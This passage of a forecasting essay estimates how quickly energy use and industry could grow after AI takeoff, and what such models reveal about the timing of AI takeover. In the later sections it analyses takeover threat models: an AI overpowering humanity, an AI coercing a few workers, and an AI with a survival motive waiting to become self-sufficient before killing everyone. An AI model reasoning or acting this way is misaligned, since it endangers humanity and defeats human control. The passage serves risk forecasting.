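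Greaves thinks this is harmless. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping, and any story about how one could do so has an equally plausible counterpart for the other. The two possibilities deserve equal probabilities, so they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the actions. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. It partly supports the sceptic, since many facts about the distant future are of this kind. A grant to a safety researcher might change where machines would build their first power station after a takeover, but the funder has no reason to expect a change for the better or for the worse.

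In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one action would have better long-run effects, other reasons to think that a different action would, and no clear way of weighing them. Greaves's example is distributing mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. Decisions about AI are often like this. Slowing down a careful company might give researchers time to make its systems safer, but it might also let a careless rival catch up.

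The distinction relies on a *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf. Under the principle, the probability that its cover is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but lower if the options are a list of colours. Greaves accepts this and defends the principle only for cases with an obvious symmetry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If that is correct, the sceptic can't rely on unforeseen details to cancel out.

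To describe complex cluelessness, Greaves explores the idea that a person should sometimes hold a set of probability assignments instead of one. In the choice between policies A and B, someone's set might include estimates of *x* from 0.1 to 0.5, some of which favour A and others B. A liberal rule would permit either policy, while a strict rule would permit neither. Under the rule that Greaves finds most promising, there is no definite fact about which policy is permissible, which might explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable. Greaves is not sure how much this matters, because people face the same kind of choice when they pick a career or decide whether to have children, and most of them just use their judgment.

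Some critics reject the use of sets of probabilities. One reply in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, was that rational people should have exact probabilities, and that their best estimates will surely differ from one problem to another. The ordinary value-of-information test applies to anyone who accepts this. Research could be even more useful to someone who does hold a set of probabilities. If a study narrowed her estimates of *x* to between 0.3 and 0.5, all of them would favour policy B, and she would have a new reason to choose it.

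### Futures that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He argues that we cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter, so ordinary expected value is a poor guide for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone. He replaces it with a version that allows for unimagined possibilities, and argues that this version does not let us compare strategies.

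DiGiovanni's later summary, also called *Cluelessness* (2026), divides the argument into three parts. First, to justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves would judge its total consequences to be better. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that idealised self would judge. Third, our understanding is that coarse.

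If this argument succeeds, it does not help the sceptic. It applies equally to preventing a takeover and to forecasting what would follow one, so it gives an impartial altruist no reason to study or work on the earlier events instead. It also removes the altruist's grounds for accepting the third premise. Someone who only wants to stop an AI system from killing her family can ignore the argument, because she isn't comparing consequences for the whole universe.

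Philosophers have not agreed on a reply. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, a decisive critique or a genuinely original solution could win up to $50,000. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, reported 76 entries. The judges gave first place to Elliott Thornley's essay on how extra options and mixtures of options affect the argument, but did not award the large prize. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

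### Irrelevant or only expensive

According to the unawareness argument, ignorance prevents us from comparing actions at all. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) instead proposes that people fail to consider some possibilities because thinking takes resources, and that an analysis can include this limit alongside its other resource constraints. That leaves ordinary uncertainty, which may still be vast.

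A formal model of this kind appears in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which describes an agent who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete. She values an action *a* as follows:

Value of *a* = ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (expected value of *a* according to what she knows)

Here ξ(*a*) is the weight she gives to outcomes she has not imagined, and *v*\* is the value she assigns to them. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and involves no surprises. Based on what she knows, an unfamiliar action would be worth only 6, but she gives a weight of 0.2 to outcomes she has not imagined. Its value is then 0.2*v*\* + 4.8, so she should try it if *v*\* is more than 26, even though what she knows favors the familiar action.

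The model has limits as a guide to AI risk. The agent has to choose *v*\* herself, and a different choice could reverse her decision. She also learns by trying repeatedly and seeing what happens, which nobody could do with an AI takeover. People have to study the later world indirectly, using methods such as economic models, historical comparisons and experiments with existing AI systems.

A question we can't answer can therefore still be relevant, because different answers might lead to different choices. But ignorance makes a reliable answer harder to get, sometimes so hard that research is not worth doing. Vinge's argument is strongest as a warning that most studies of the later world will be too unreliable to change a choice, like the funder's study that was right only 75% of the time. The argument would be weaker if people had a good record of forecasting comparable changes, and stronger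 if a series of confident forecasts had failed.

### What else researchers could be doing

The sceptic could give up all three premises and still argue that time spent on the later world would do more good elsewhere. Stein-Perlman had already considered how researchers direct their attention in a guide to ten "frames" for AI strategy, published nine months before his comment to Kokotajlo (Stein-Perlman, 2023). He described frames as ways of looking at an issue that include cues about what to pay attention to and what to ignore.

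Nearer questions are still unresolved. Two researchers who worked through Karnofsky's scenario estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an AI-caused existential catastrophe. One gave 25%, and thought that doubling or halving the effort put into reducing AI risk would change the risk by about 3% of its size. The other gave 56% and thought the change would be about 0.4%. A study that settled this disagreement would help people decide how much to spend on safety work in the next few years. It would probably also be easier to check than a study of the world after a takeover, because researchers can already test some methods of controlling AI systems on existing ones. If the AI Futures Project is right that automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027, there may not be time for both studies, and better-informed people or AI systems might later answer the remote questions more easily.

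This is a strong argument against moving a large part of the field to work on the distant aftermath, but a much weaker one against a few days' work by someone who has noticed that a grant or policy depends on a neglected assumption about that period. Researchers often learn more in their first few days on a neglected question than on their hundredth day on a popular one. To overcome the objection, a researcher would have to name the decision that the answer could change and show that she could get a good enough answer in time.

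## How fast energy use could grow after takeoff

A thousandfold rise in energy use could take four years (Kokotajlo) or a century or more (Erdil), depending on how quickly machines could build more machines and power plants.

The ten doublings required would take ten years at one doubling a year. At one a month, they would take ten months, leaving governments very little time to respond. Kokotajlo's figure of four years implies a doubling about every five months.

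Kokotajlo sketched how growth might go if doublings were faster than that. Suppose 1,000 tons of machinery can copy itself and doubles in mass every month. It would reach about 4 million tons after a year and about 16 billion after two. Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the result. After one year, there would be only 64,000 tons if the machinery doubled every two months, but about 67 billion if it doubled every two weeks.

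The world now uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If the machinery needed as much power per kilogram as a body does, 16 billion tons of it would use slightly more than the world does today. Increasing energy use to a thousand times today's level would take roughly ten more doublings, or 34 months in all. That would leave a little over one of Kokotajlo's four years to design and build the first 1,000 tons. However, nobody has built such machinery, and the monthly doubling is an assumption.

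### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar, who study the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate the doubling time from existing factories, robots and animals. They expect physical growth to speed up later than AI research, because physical tasks are harder to automate and building a robot factory takes longer than training a better AI model.

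They divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, so good direction might make a typical worker about twice as productive. Better management might triple what firms produce, and the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappeared. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold gain, which they treat as roughly 10-fold and achievable within a few years. If energy use rose in step, this stage would account for more than three of the ten doublings.

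According to a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objected that a few workers may be many times better than average, in which case the gain could be much larger. But skill is not the only limit, because even an expertly directed steelworker needs ore, a furnace and electricity.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories and machines that robots need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the first doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology.

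The first estimate starts from what factories produce. In 2022, American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they used. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. The authors think this figure is optimistic in some respects, but it leaves out the benefit of having AI run the factories, which might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

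The second way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A simple calculation gives five months, but the authors think this is too short and raise it to between one and two years. If half the cost of building a robot is human thinking that AI could do cheaply, the doubling time falls back to about a year. They trust this method less than the first. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both rely on today's prices, which mass automation would change drastically.

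Later doublings should be faster, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. For the American economy as a whole, research suggests that costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots became half as costly to make, they could multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after somewhere between one and five doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter by the same proportion, a thousandfold rise takes:

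| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 10 (the slowest energy industries) | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 (the American economy as a whole) | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's four-year timeline therefore doesn't require machines to double every month from the start, but it does require power plants to keep up with robots. The authors warn that if some essential kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than the rest, it could slow everything down.

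The formula can't hold forever, because with three doublings per halving of cost, it would give infinitely many doublings in less than five years. Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things. Small objects are faster to build, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a limit. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so they take a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed.

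A reader objected in the comments that this should be a lower bound on the top speed, because evolution need not produce the fastest possible design. That seems right for copying. But fruit flies multiply that quickly only on food that other organisms have already made, and a machine that copies itself in days might still be unable to build a power station.

Available energy also limits how many robots there could be. If robots as efficient as the human body used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, there could be about 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many humanoid robots as companies had built at the time of this estimate. Even with slow learning, the time it takes the number of robots to double would fall to a few days before they reached that limit. A thousandfold rise in energy use would need about twice as much power as these robots would use.

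### A model of the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026). The estimate uses American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, making steel takes ore, coal, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel. For the economy to grow at a given rate, every industry has to supply the others, replace whatever wears out, and produce enough equipment to keep expanding. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all of them can do this at once.

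Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work but no other technology improves. The table below shows his results when factories run around the clock except for realistic maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
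| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New plant takes time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots has a limited effect on how fast the economy doubles. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would earn back its cost in six weeks, but the economy would take much longer to double because the factories, mines and power lines have to double too. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 11 months to 18.

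These figures describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In Binder's model of the transition, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of expensive equipment. This result matters more for forecasting energy use than the headline figure of one doubling a year. Kokotajlo allowed four years for ten doublings, but Binder's model produces only one in that time. If each doubling after the second took a year, a thousandfold rise would take about 14 years.

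Binder considers his assumptions conservative. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets firms change how they produce things, using only methods that already exist or once did. Factories without people don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, so firms would build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. They could also return to some methods from 1947, when a steel mill used more workers and less machinery. With these changes, the maximum growth rate rises to a doubling every four to eight months.

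Going much faster is difficult because building things takes time. Binder illustrates this with an economy that makes a single good, in which

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

Here *g* is the growth rate, *a* is how much new equipment each unit of equipment makes in a year, and *L* is the delay before new equipment starts work. Suppose the delay is six months and the economy doubles every month. The economy then doubles six times before each new machine starts work, so every machine has to produce 2⁶ = 64 times as much as it would need to with no delay. With a one-month delay, it has to produce only twice as much. Monthly doublings therefore depend on very fast construction as well as very productive machines.

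Smaller machines might make faster growth possible. An engineer who commented on the series calculated that machinery one-fifth the usual size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes finish sooner at a smaller scale. The small machines would then have to build full-sized ones. The calculation is much cruder than Binder's, but it suggests one way his models of existing industry might underestimate later growth.

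### Objections to rapid growth

Energy use has grown far more slowly in the past. Its fastest doubling since 1800 took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and the next took about 40. *Energy requirements of the singularity* puts the average doubling time at 44.8 years for all energy and 19.3 years for electricity. At those rates, a thousandfold rise would take roughly 450 years for all energy and 190 years for electricity.

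Binder replies that a shortage of workers held back past growth. More factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. An economy that can manufacture its own workers can reinvest much more. History might therefore be a poor guide to growth after takeoff, but only if machines can do nearly all the work.

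Better computers have not sped up growth so far. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, says this is because computers have been able to do only a small part of the economy's work, and more computing is of little use when everything else stays scarce. Doubling computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, and he expects that fraction to rise as AI takes over more tasks. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. A takeoff confined to software might therefore do little to raise energy use until robots caught up.

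Another objection is that a large power plant takes five to ten years to build. AI might not shorten this much, but it could build many plants at once. Suppose an economy would double every year if new equipment started work immediately. Under Binder's formula, it would still double about every three years if all new equipment took five years to start work, and ten doublings would take about 31 years. Delays that long would rule out Kokotajlo's forecast, but growth would still be extraordinary by past standards. Construction can also be much faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up most structures in three to six months.

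Fuel is a more serious problem. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last about 250 years at the rate people now use energy. At 1,000 times that rate, they would last three months, and known uranium might last a year or two with reprocessing. Exploration would add to both, but a thousandfold rise would almost certainly need sunlight or fusion. Metals seem to be less of a limit. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

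Switching to electricity would slow growth without stopping it. Before construction delays, the doubling time in Binder's model is about 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and about 17 months with nuclear power. A commenter on the series objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. If so, the solar economy would need more batteries or have to stop some machines at night, and either would lengthen the doubling time.

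Governments might also forbid or delay this growth. Shulman expects some places to become regulatory havens, as Dubai has done for other industries, because a country that allowed the robots could become many times richer than one that did not. Binder also argued, in Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth*, that competition makes restraint unstable. But havens would still need minerals and machine tools, or trading partners willing to supply them, and countries have sometimes managed to restrict dangerous technologies. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Regulation is a much weaker objection to forecasts of growth after an AI takeover, since human governments could no longer enforce it.

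Finally, some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it, since everyone could move to that task. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But 20-fold growth is fewer than five doublings. Production could grow a thousandfold without more workers only if people were needed for no more than about one task in a thousand.

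In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) took many of these objections seriously without ruling out rapid growth. They reviewed the case for AI making the world economy grow about ten times faster. They gave three main reasons to expect this: AI workers would restore increasing returns to scale, their numbers could rise quickly, and automating many tasks within a short time would itself cause a jump in output. They also tentatively assessed nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

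If economic growth rose from about 3% a year to 30%, output would double every 2.6 years and grow a thousandfold in about 26 years. Energy use might grow more slowly than output. Use per person has stayed roughly the same since the 1970s, even though people have become richer.

Erdil's 2023 median forecasts imply that energy use will have risen a thousandfold 114 years after remote work is automated. That is one doubling about every 11 years, or every 15 years if counted from 2023. Even in this "slow" forecast, energy use would double faster than it ever has.

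### What drives the disagreement

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 200:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest past doubling of energy use | 18 years | 180 years |
| Erdil's 2023 medians | about 11 years | 114 years |
| Electricity as today's economy automates | 4 years, then 2 | 22 years if the rest take 2 years each |
| Automated economy, all output reinvested | 9–14 months | 7.5–12 years |
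| Robots that get cheaper with experience | 1 year at first | 2–6 years |
| Automated economy with redesigned methods | 4–8 months | 3–7 years |
| Kokotajlo's sketch | 1 month | 10 months |

The largest gap between estimates comes from whether machines can do nearly all physical work. If they can't, growth remains tied to the number of people, and past growth is a good guide. If they can, growth depends mainly on whether AI invents better ways of making things. Binder's shortest doubling time using existing and historical methods is about four months, and anything much faster needs technology that nobody has demonstrated. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doublings, which would depend on such inventions.

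The speed of growth also depends on starting conditions and how much output is reinvested. Today's economy would need years to build enough power plants and machine tools. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested only half its output would double about every 20 months, but he expects competition between countries and companies to raise that share.

Present-day robot production is weaker evidence about growth after takeoff than it seems. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Output of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months. Robotic arms are a much more established product, with 570,000 made that year, and their output was doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War and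 drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, a surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster.

These are rates for factories that people run and that depend on a far larger supply chain. A small industry can double quickly by taking steel, chips and workers from the rest of the economy, but a whole economy cannot grow this way. Robots would also add little to energy use at first. If humanoid production doubled every six months for five years, manufacturers would be making about 16 million a year. At one kilowatt each, a year's output would raise the world's energy use by less than a thousandth. So faster construction of power stations would be better evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast than a boom in humanoid robots.

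### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In his interview, Shulman describes this as the hardest physical limit to engineer around. A thousandfold rise would bring energy use to 20,000 terawatts, about 12% of the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth. That would average about 40 watts per square metre over the planet's whole surface.

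Earth now absorbs about 235 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates roughly as much. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so to get rid of another 40 watts Earth would have to warm by a factor of

((235 + 40) / 235)^(1/4) ≈ 1.04

In a simple calculation that leaves out the greenhouse effect, Earth's temperature is 254 kelvin, or −19 °C. A 4% increase would add about 10 degrees. Methane from thawing permafrost and extra water vapour would probably add more warming, with disastrous effects for people, although the oceans would take decades to warm fully.

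Most of this heating comes in the last few doublings. The same calculation gives only about 1 degree of warming at 100 times today's energy use, but 19 degrees at 2,000 times. Heat would therefore do little to slow the first six or seven doublings. If each doubling took a month, energy use could pass the level people can tolerate long before the climate had fully warmed in response.

The source of the energy also matters. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, an essay on the physics of computing, call solar power on the ground thermally safe because it only redirects sunlight that was already arriving. This is roughly true where panels cover dark surfaces, which already turned most of the sunlight into heat. But panels are darker than desert sand, so they add heat there.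 If a panel converts 25% of sunlight into electricity and reflects 10%, on ground that used to reflect 30%, Earth absorbs an extra 20% of the sunlight falling there. Each unit of electricity then comes with about 0.8 units of new heat, compared with 0.2 units on ground that used to reflect 15%.

Ground-based solar power would run short of space as well. At 25% efficiency, generating 20,000 terawatts would require 80,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly half of all that reaches the planet, and the atmosphere blocks some of it before it reaches the ground. Shulman suggests that very efficient panels might harvest 5% or 10% of the total. Harvesting 10% would support slightly less than a thousandfold rise in energy use.

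Because of these limits, whoever controlled the machines would have a reason to move some of them into space, at least if they wanted to keep Earth habitable. Computers are good candidates because they can send their results back by radio. Collecting 20,000 terawatts in orbit at 50% efficiency would take panels with about the area of Africa. Cooling would also be hard, because machines in a vacuum can shed heat only by radiation. Zhu and Zhu point out that data centres using gigawatts would need radiators covering several square kilometres, and that each data centre would have to run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch.

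According to Shulman, the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. An economy already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would need another 31 doublings to use it all, which would take 31 years at one doubling a year. *Energy requirements of the singularity* explains that exponential growth would then have to end, because nothing can travel to new stars faster than light.

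## What models of the later world reveal about earlier forecasts

When Stein-Perlman asked Kokotajlo what would take four years, he was asking about the end of a forecast, but the answer cleared up something about its beginning. Besides separating what AI could do from what it would actually be doing, Kokotajlo put four milestones in order:

1. AI can do nearly all remote tasks.
2. AI can overpower humanity.
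3. AI can do every task, including physical ones.
4. AI actually does every task.

A firm might not trust an AI system with its accounts until years after the system could do them, and physical work also requires building robots. The thousandfold rise in energy use depends mainly on the third and fourth milestones, whereas the danger of an AI takeover begins with the second. Someone could therefore be wrong by decades about when energy use will rise and still be right about when AI becomes dangerous.

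The order of events also affects which warning signs to look for. If Kokotajlo is right about the order, AI could overpower humanity while most people still have jobs, so employment figures would give little warning. It would also be a mistake to treat full offices in 2027 as evidence against his forecast.

### Checking whether the dates fit together

Kokotajlo's four years have to cover both the time AI needs to take over the physical economy and the ten doublings of energy use that follow. If the takeover of physical work lasts *P* years and each doubling lasts *D* years on average, the total wait is

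*T* = *P* + 10*D*

If *P* is two years, the doublings have to fit into the other two years, so each takes 2.4 months. Binder's models of existing technology don't produce doublings that fast, so the forecast depends on new inventions.

A forecaster who expects energy use to double once a year can't keep all of these numbers. For ten yearly doublings to end in 2031, they would have had to start in 2021, two years before the conversation. She could move the energy date to 2039, or keep 2031 and give up yearly doublings. Dropping the assumption that growth starts only after full automation would not let her keep both, because even if the doublings began as soon as AI could do remote work, in 2027, they would last until 2037.

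This arithmetic can show the forecaster that one of her beliefs is wrong, but not which one. If she changes only the energy date, her beliefs about the years before a takeover stay the same, and Stein-Perlman could fairly say that nothing relevant has changed. The check matters more when the earlier and later parts of her forecast rest on the same assumption. For example, she may have expected very fast doublings because she thought superhuman researchers could solve any engineering problem in weeks. If evidence about construction times changes her mind about that, she should also reconsider how quickly those researchers could develop better chips or new weapons, and therefore how soon AI could overpower humanity.

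Erdil's medians were 114 years apart. With yearly doublings, *P* would be 104 years. If *P* were only 20 years, each doubling would take more than nine years. So he might have expected physical work to take a century to automate, in which case AI systems would need human workers for generations. Or he might have expected an automated economy to grow slowly, or governments to hold growth back, which they could do only if they were still powerful long after AI could do remote work. Asking Erdil about energy use in 2177 could therefore reveal what he believed about people losing control of AI.

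However, the gap between two medians can be misleading. A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that energy use will never rise a thousandfold, and that otherwise it will do so exactly ten years after AI can do remote work. Her median for energy use is the date by which she thinks the rise is 50% likely. Since she gives the rise only a 60% chance of ever happening, her median falls ten years after the date by which she thinks remote automation is 83% likely (0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83). If she gives remote automation a 50% chance by 2063 and an 83% chance by 2150, her medians are 2063 and 2160, which are 97 years apart, even though she expects the rise to come ten years after remote automation if it happens at all. It is better to ask forecasters directly how long they expect the wait to be and how likely it is that the second event will never happen.

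### When AI could do without people

In Kokotajlo's ordering, AI could overpower humanity before it could do every physical task. An AI system that seized power in between would still need people to mine copper and repair power lines. Self-sufficient AI, the milestone Cotra proposed, would end this dependence.

Cotra and Lee debated when that would happen in the magazine *Asterisk*. Under Cotra's definition, the machines must be able to increase their numbers as well as maintain themselves, which means mining quartz and turning it into chips. She thought AI would more likely than not meet this definition within 10 years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years. He gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

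Lee has reported on robots for years and has found that they spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the interview, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small robots delivered lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need too much human maintenance for the profit they make. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Human hands have many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades with food and rest. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

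Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make robots with existing bodies useful fairly quickly. She expects companies to automate chip factories because they can't build new ones fast enough to meet demand.

Lee doubts that AI systems would know enough to run those factories alone. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving their machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra replies that developers would have a financial reason to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

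Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. Cotra asked him to suppose that everyone agreed the robots were good enough and that production was doubling every year. If manufacturers start at 10,000 robots a year, which Cotra says is roughly the current rate, they will have made about 10 million after 10 years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. Yearly doubling therefore fits Lee's range better than Cotra's 10 years. If output doubled every six months, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, they would reach 100 million in about seven years, provided that the robots lasted that long.

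Cotra could be right without 100 million humanoid robots, though, because specialised machines might do much of the work. She also thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee suspects this would take decades. Their disagreement about robots is thus partly a disagreement about takeoff, since they differ on how quickly minds far better than ours could invent new technology.

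### How many people the machines still need

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy. One is how many people a given population of AI systems needs in order to keep going. Another is whether those people need expert knowledge or could wear head-mounted cameras and follow instructions from AI through an earpiece.

Cotra thought it plausible that a few thousand people could fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread all over the world. If a machine breaks in a Chilean mine, someone has to be there to fix it. Lee still accepted that AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

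The number of people an AI system needs matters because workers who can refuse to cooperate have some power. A system that needed ten million people would have to keep a large part of society working. If it needed a thousand, it might manage with a few people it had threatened or who had joined it willingly. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain, including chip factories and power plants, and to track how this number falls.

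Cotra and Lee both named signs to watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra would look at improvements in robot hands, the number of humanoid robots companies make, and progress in general-purpose robotics. If that progress stopped, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would look at the number of humanoid robots, their cost, and how easy they are to repair. Rapid growth in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

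Cotra and Lee would disagree about what a boom in specialised robots, without many humanoid ones, would mean. Cotra would see it as progress towards self-sufficiency, because machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would see it as a sign that people would remain essential, with robots doing 95–99% of each job and a person doing the rest. Settling this would require knowing whether the human share was shrinking, which Cotra's map would measure.

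### When an AI could afford human extinction

An AI system that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before it could survive without them. Cotra says that self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for AI systems to drive humanity fully extinct. On Cotra's timeline, a cautious AI could be in a position to do this within a decade, while on Lee's it would probably have to wait until at least the 2040s.

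This also corrects a detail of Stein-Perlman's comment, in which he expected everyone to die before 99% automation. With a cautious AI, automation would come first, at least for the work its own survival depended on.

An AI system could kill everyone slightly before it had all the skills it needed to survive without people, if it was confident of learning the rest before its spare parts ran out. With a ten-year supply of chips, for example, it could survive if restarting chip production took five years, but not if it took twenty. It might also act too early because it misjudged how long this would take. Terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen without caring what happened to the machines afterwards, and an AI might pursue a goal that did not require it to survive.

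Lee's long timeline is therefore somewhat reassuring about deliberate extinction, but much less so about takeover. Anyone who mainly fears losing control has to plan for the second of Kokotajlo's milestones, which could come many years before machines can maintain themselves.

### The argument from an empty sky

Self-sufficient machines could keep expanding after their makers died, perhaps to other stars. Some writers have used this prediction as evidence about AI risk. They argue that if other civilisations had built such machines, we should be able to see them.

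The argument starts from the *Great Filter*, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. The universe contains an enormous amount of matter, but we see no civilisation spreading between the stars, so at least one step from matter to such a civilisation must be very hard. That step may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves.

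*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an online essay about "unfriendly AI", quotes Hanson's remark that a filter ahead of us could not be a hostile superintelligence "because that should be visible". A machine that destroyed its makers and spread across the galaxy would be the kind of expanding civilisation that we don't see. The researcher Katja Grace had developed the argument in 2010 in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She reasoned that if AI on Earth is going to expand in this way, we must be the first in our part of the universe to reach this point, so the whole Great Filter must be behind us.

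The mathematics is simple. If *N* civilisations near enough for us to see have reached our stage, and each had a probability *q* of producing AI that visibly expands, the chance of an empty sky is

(1 − *q*)^*N*

With 100 civilisations and a 10% chance for each, this is about 1 in 38,000. We can therefore be fairly sure that *N* and *q* are not both large, but *q* could still be high if *N* is zero. As *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* acknowledges, intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the development of AI.

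A made-up example shows how much this should change our estimate of our own risk. Suppose that either we are alone or 100 other civilisations have reached our stage. At first we think *q* is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and we assume the same figure applies to us.

| Initial chance that we are alone | Chance that *q* is 10%, after seeing an empty sky | The same, using the self-indication assumption |
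|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 1% |
| 90% | 48% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% | 34% |

In the middle column, an empty sky lowers our average estimate of the risk modestly at most. The estimate falls from about 5% to 3.5% in the first row and only to 4.8% in the second. Someone who already thought intelligent life was rare learns almost nothing about AI from an empty sky.

The last column depends on the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), a disputed principle that a possible world is more likely the more observers it contains in our situation. Under SIA, a world with 101 civilisations at our stage gets 101 times as much weight as a world with one. An AI that expands visibly would have to be the first nearby, so SIA counts heavily against visible expansion.

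SIA also makes it likely that a filter is still ahead of us, as Grace (2010) had pointed out in *SIA doomsday*, because many civilisations reach our stage in worlds where the filter comes later. A person who accepts SIA should worry less about expanding AI but more about other disasters. One reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concluded that there would have to be some unidentified danger much more likely than an uncontrolled AI. This could matter to a funder choosing between AI safety and other work to prevent extinction.

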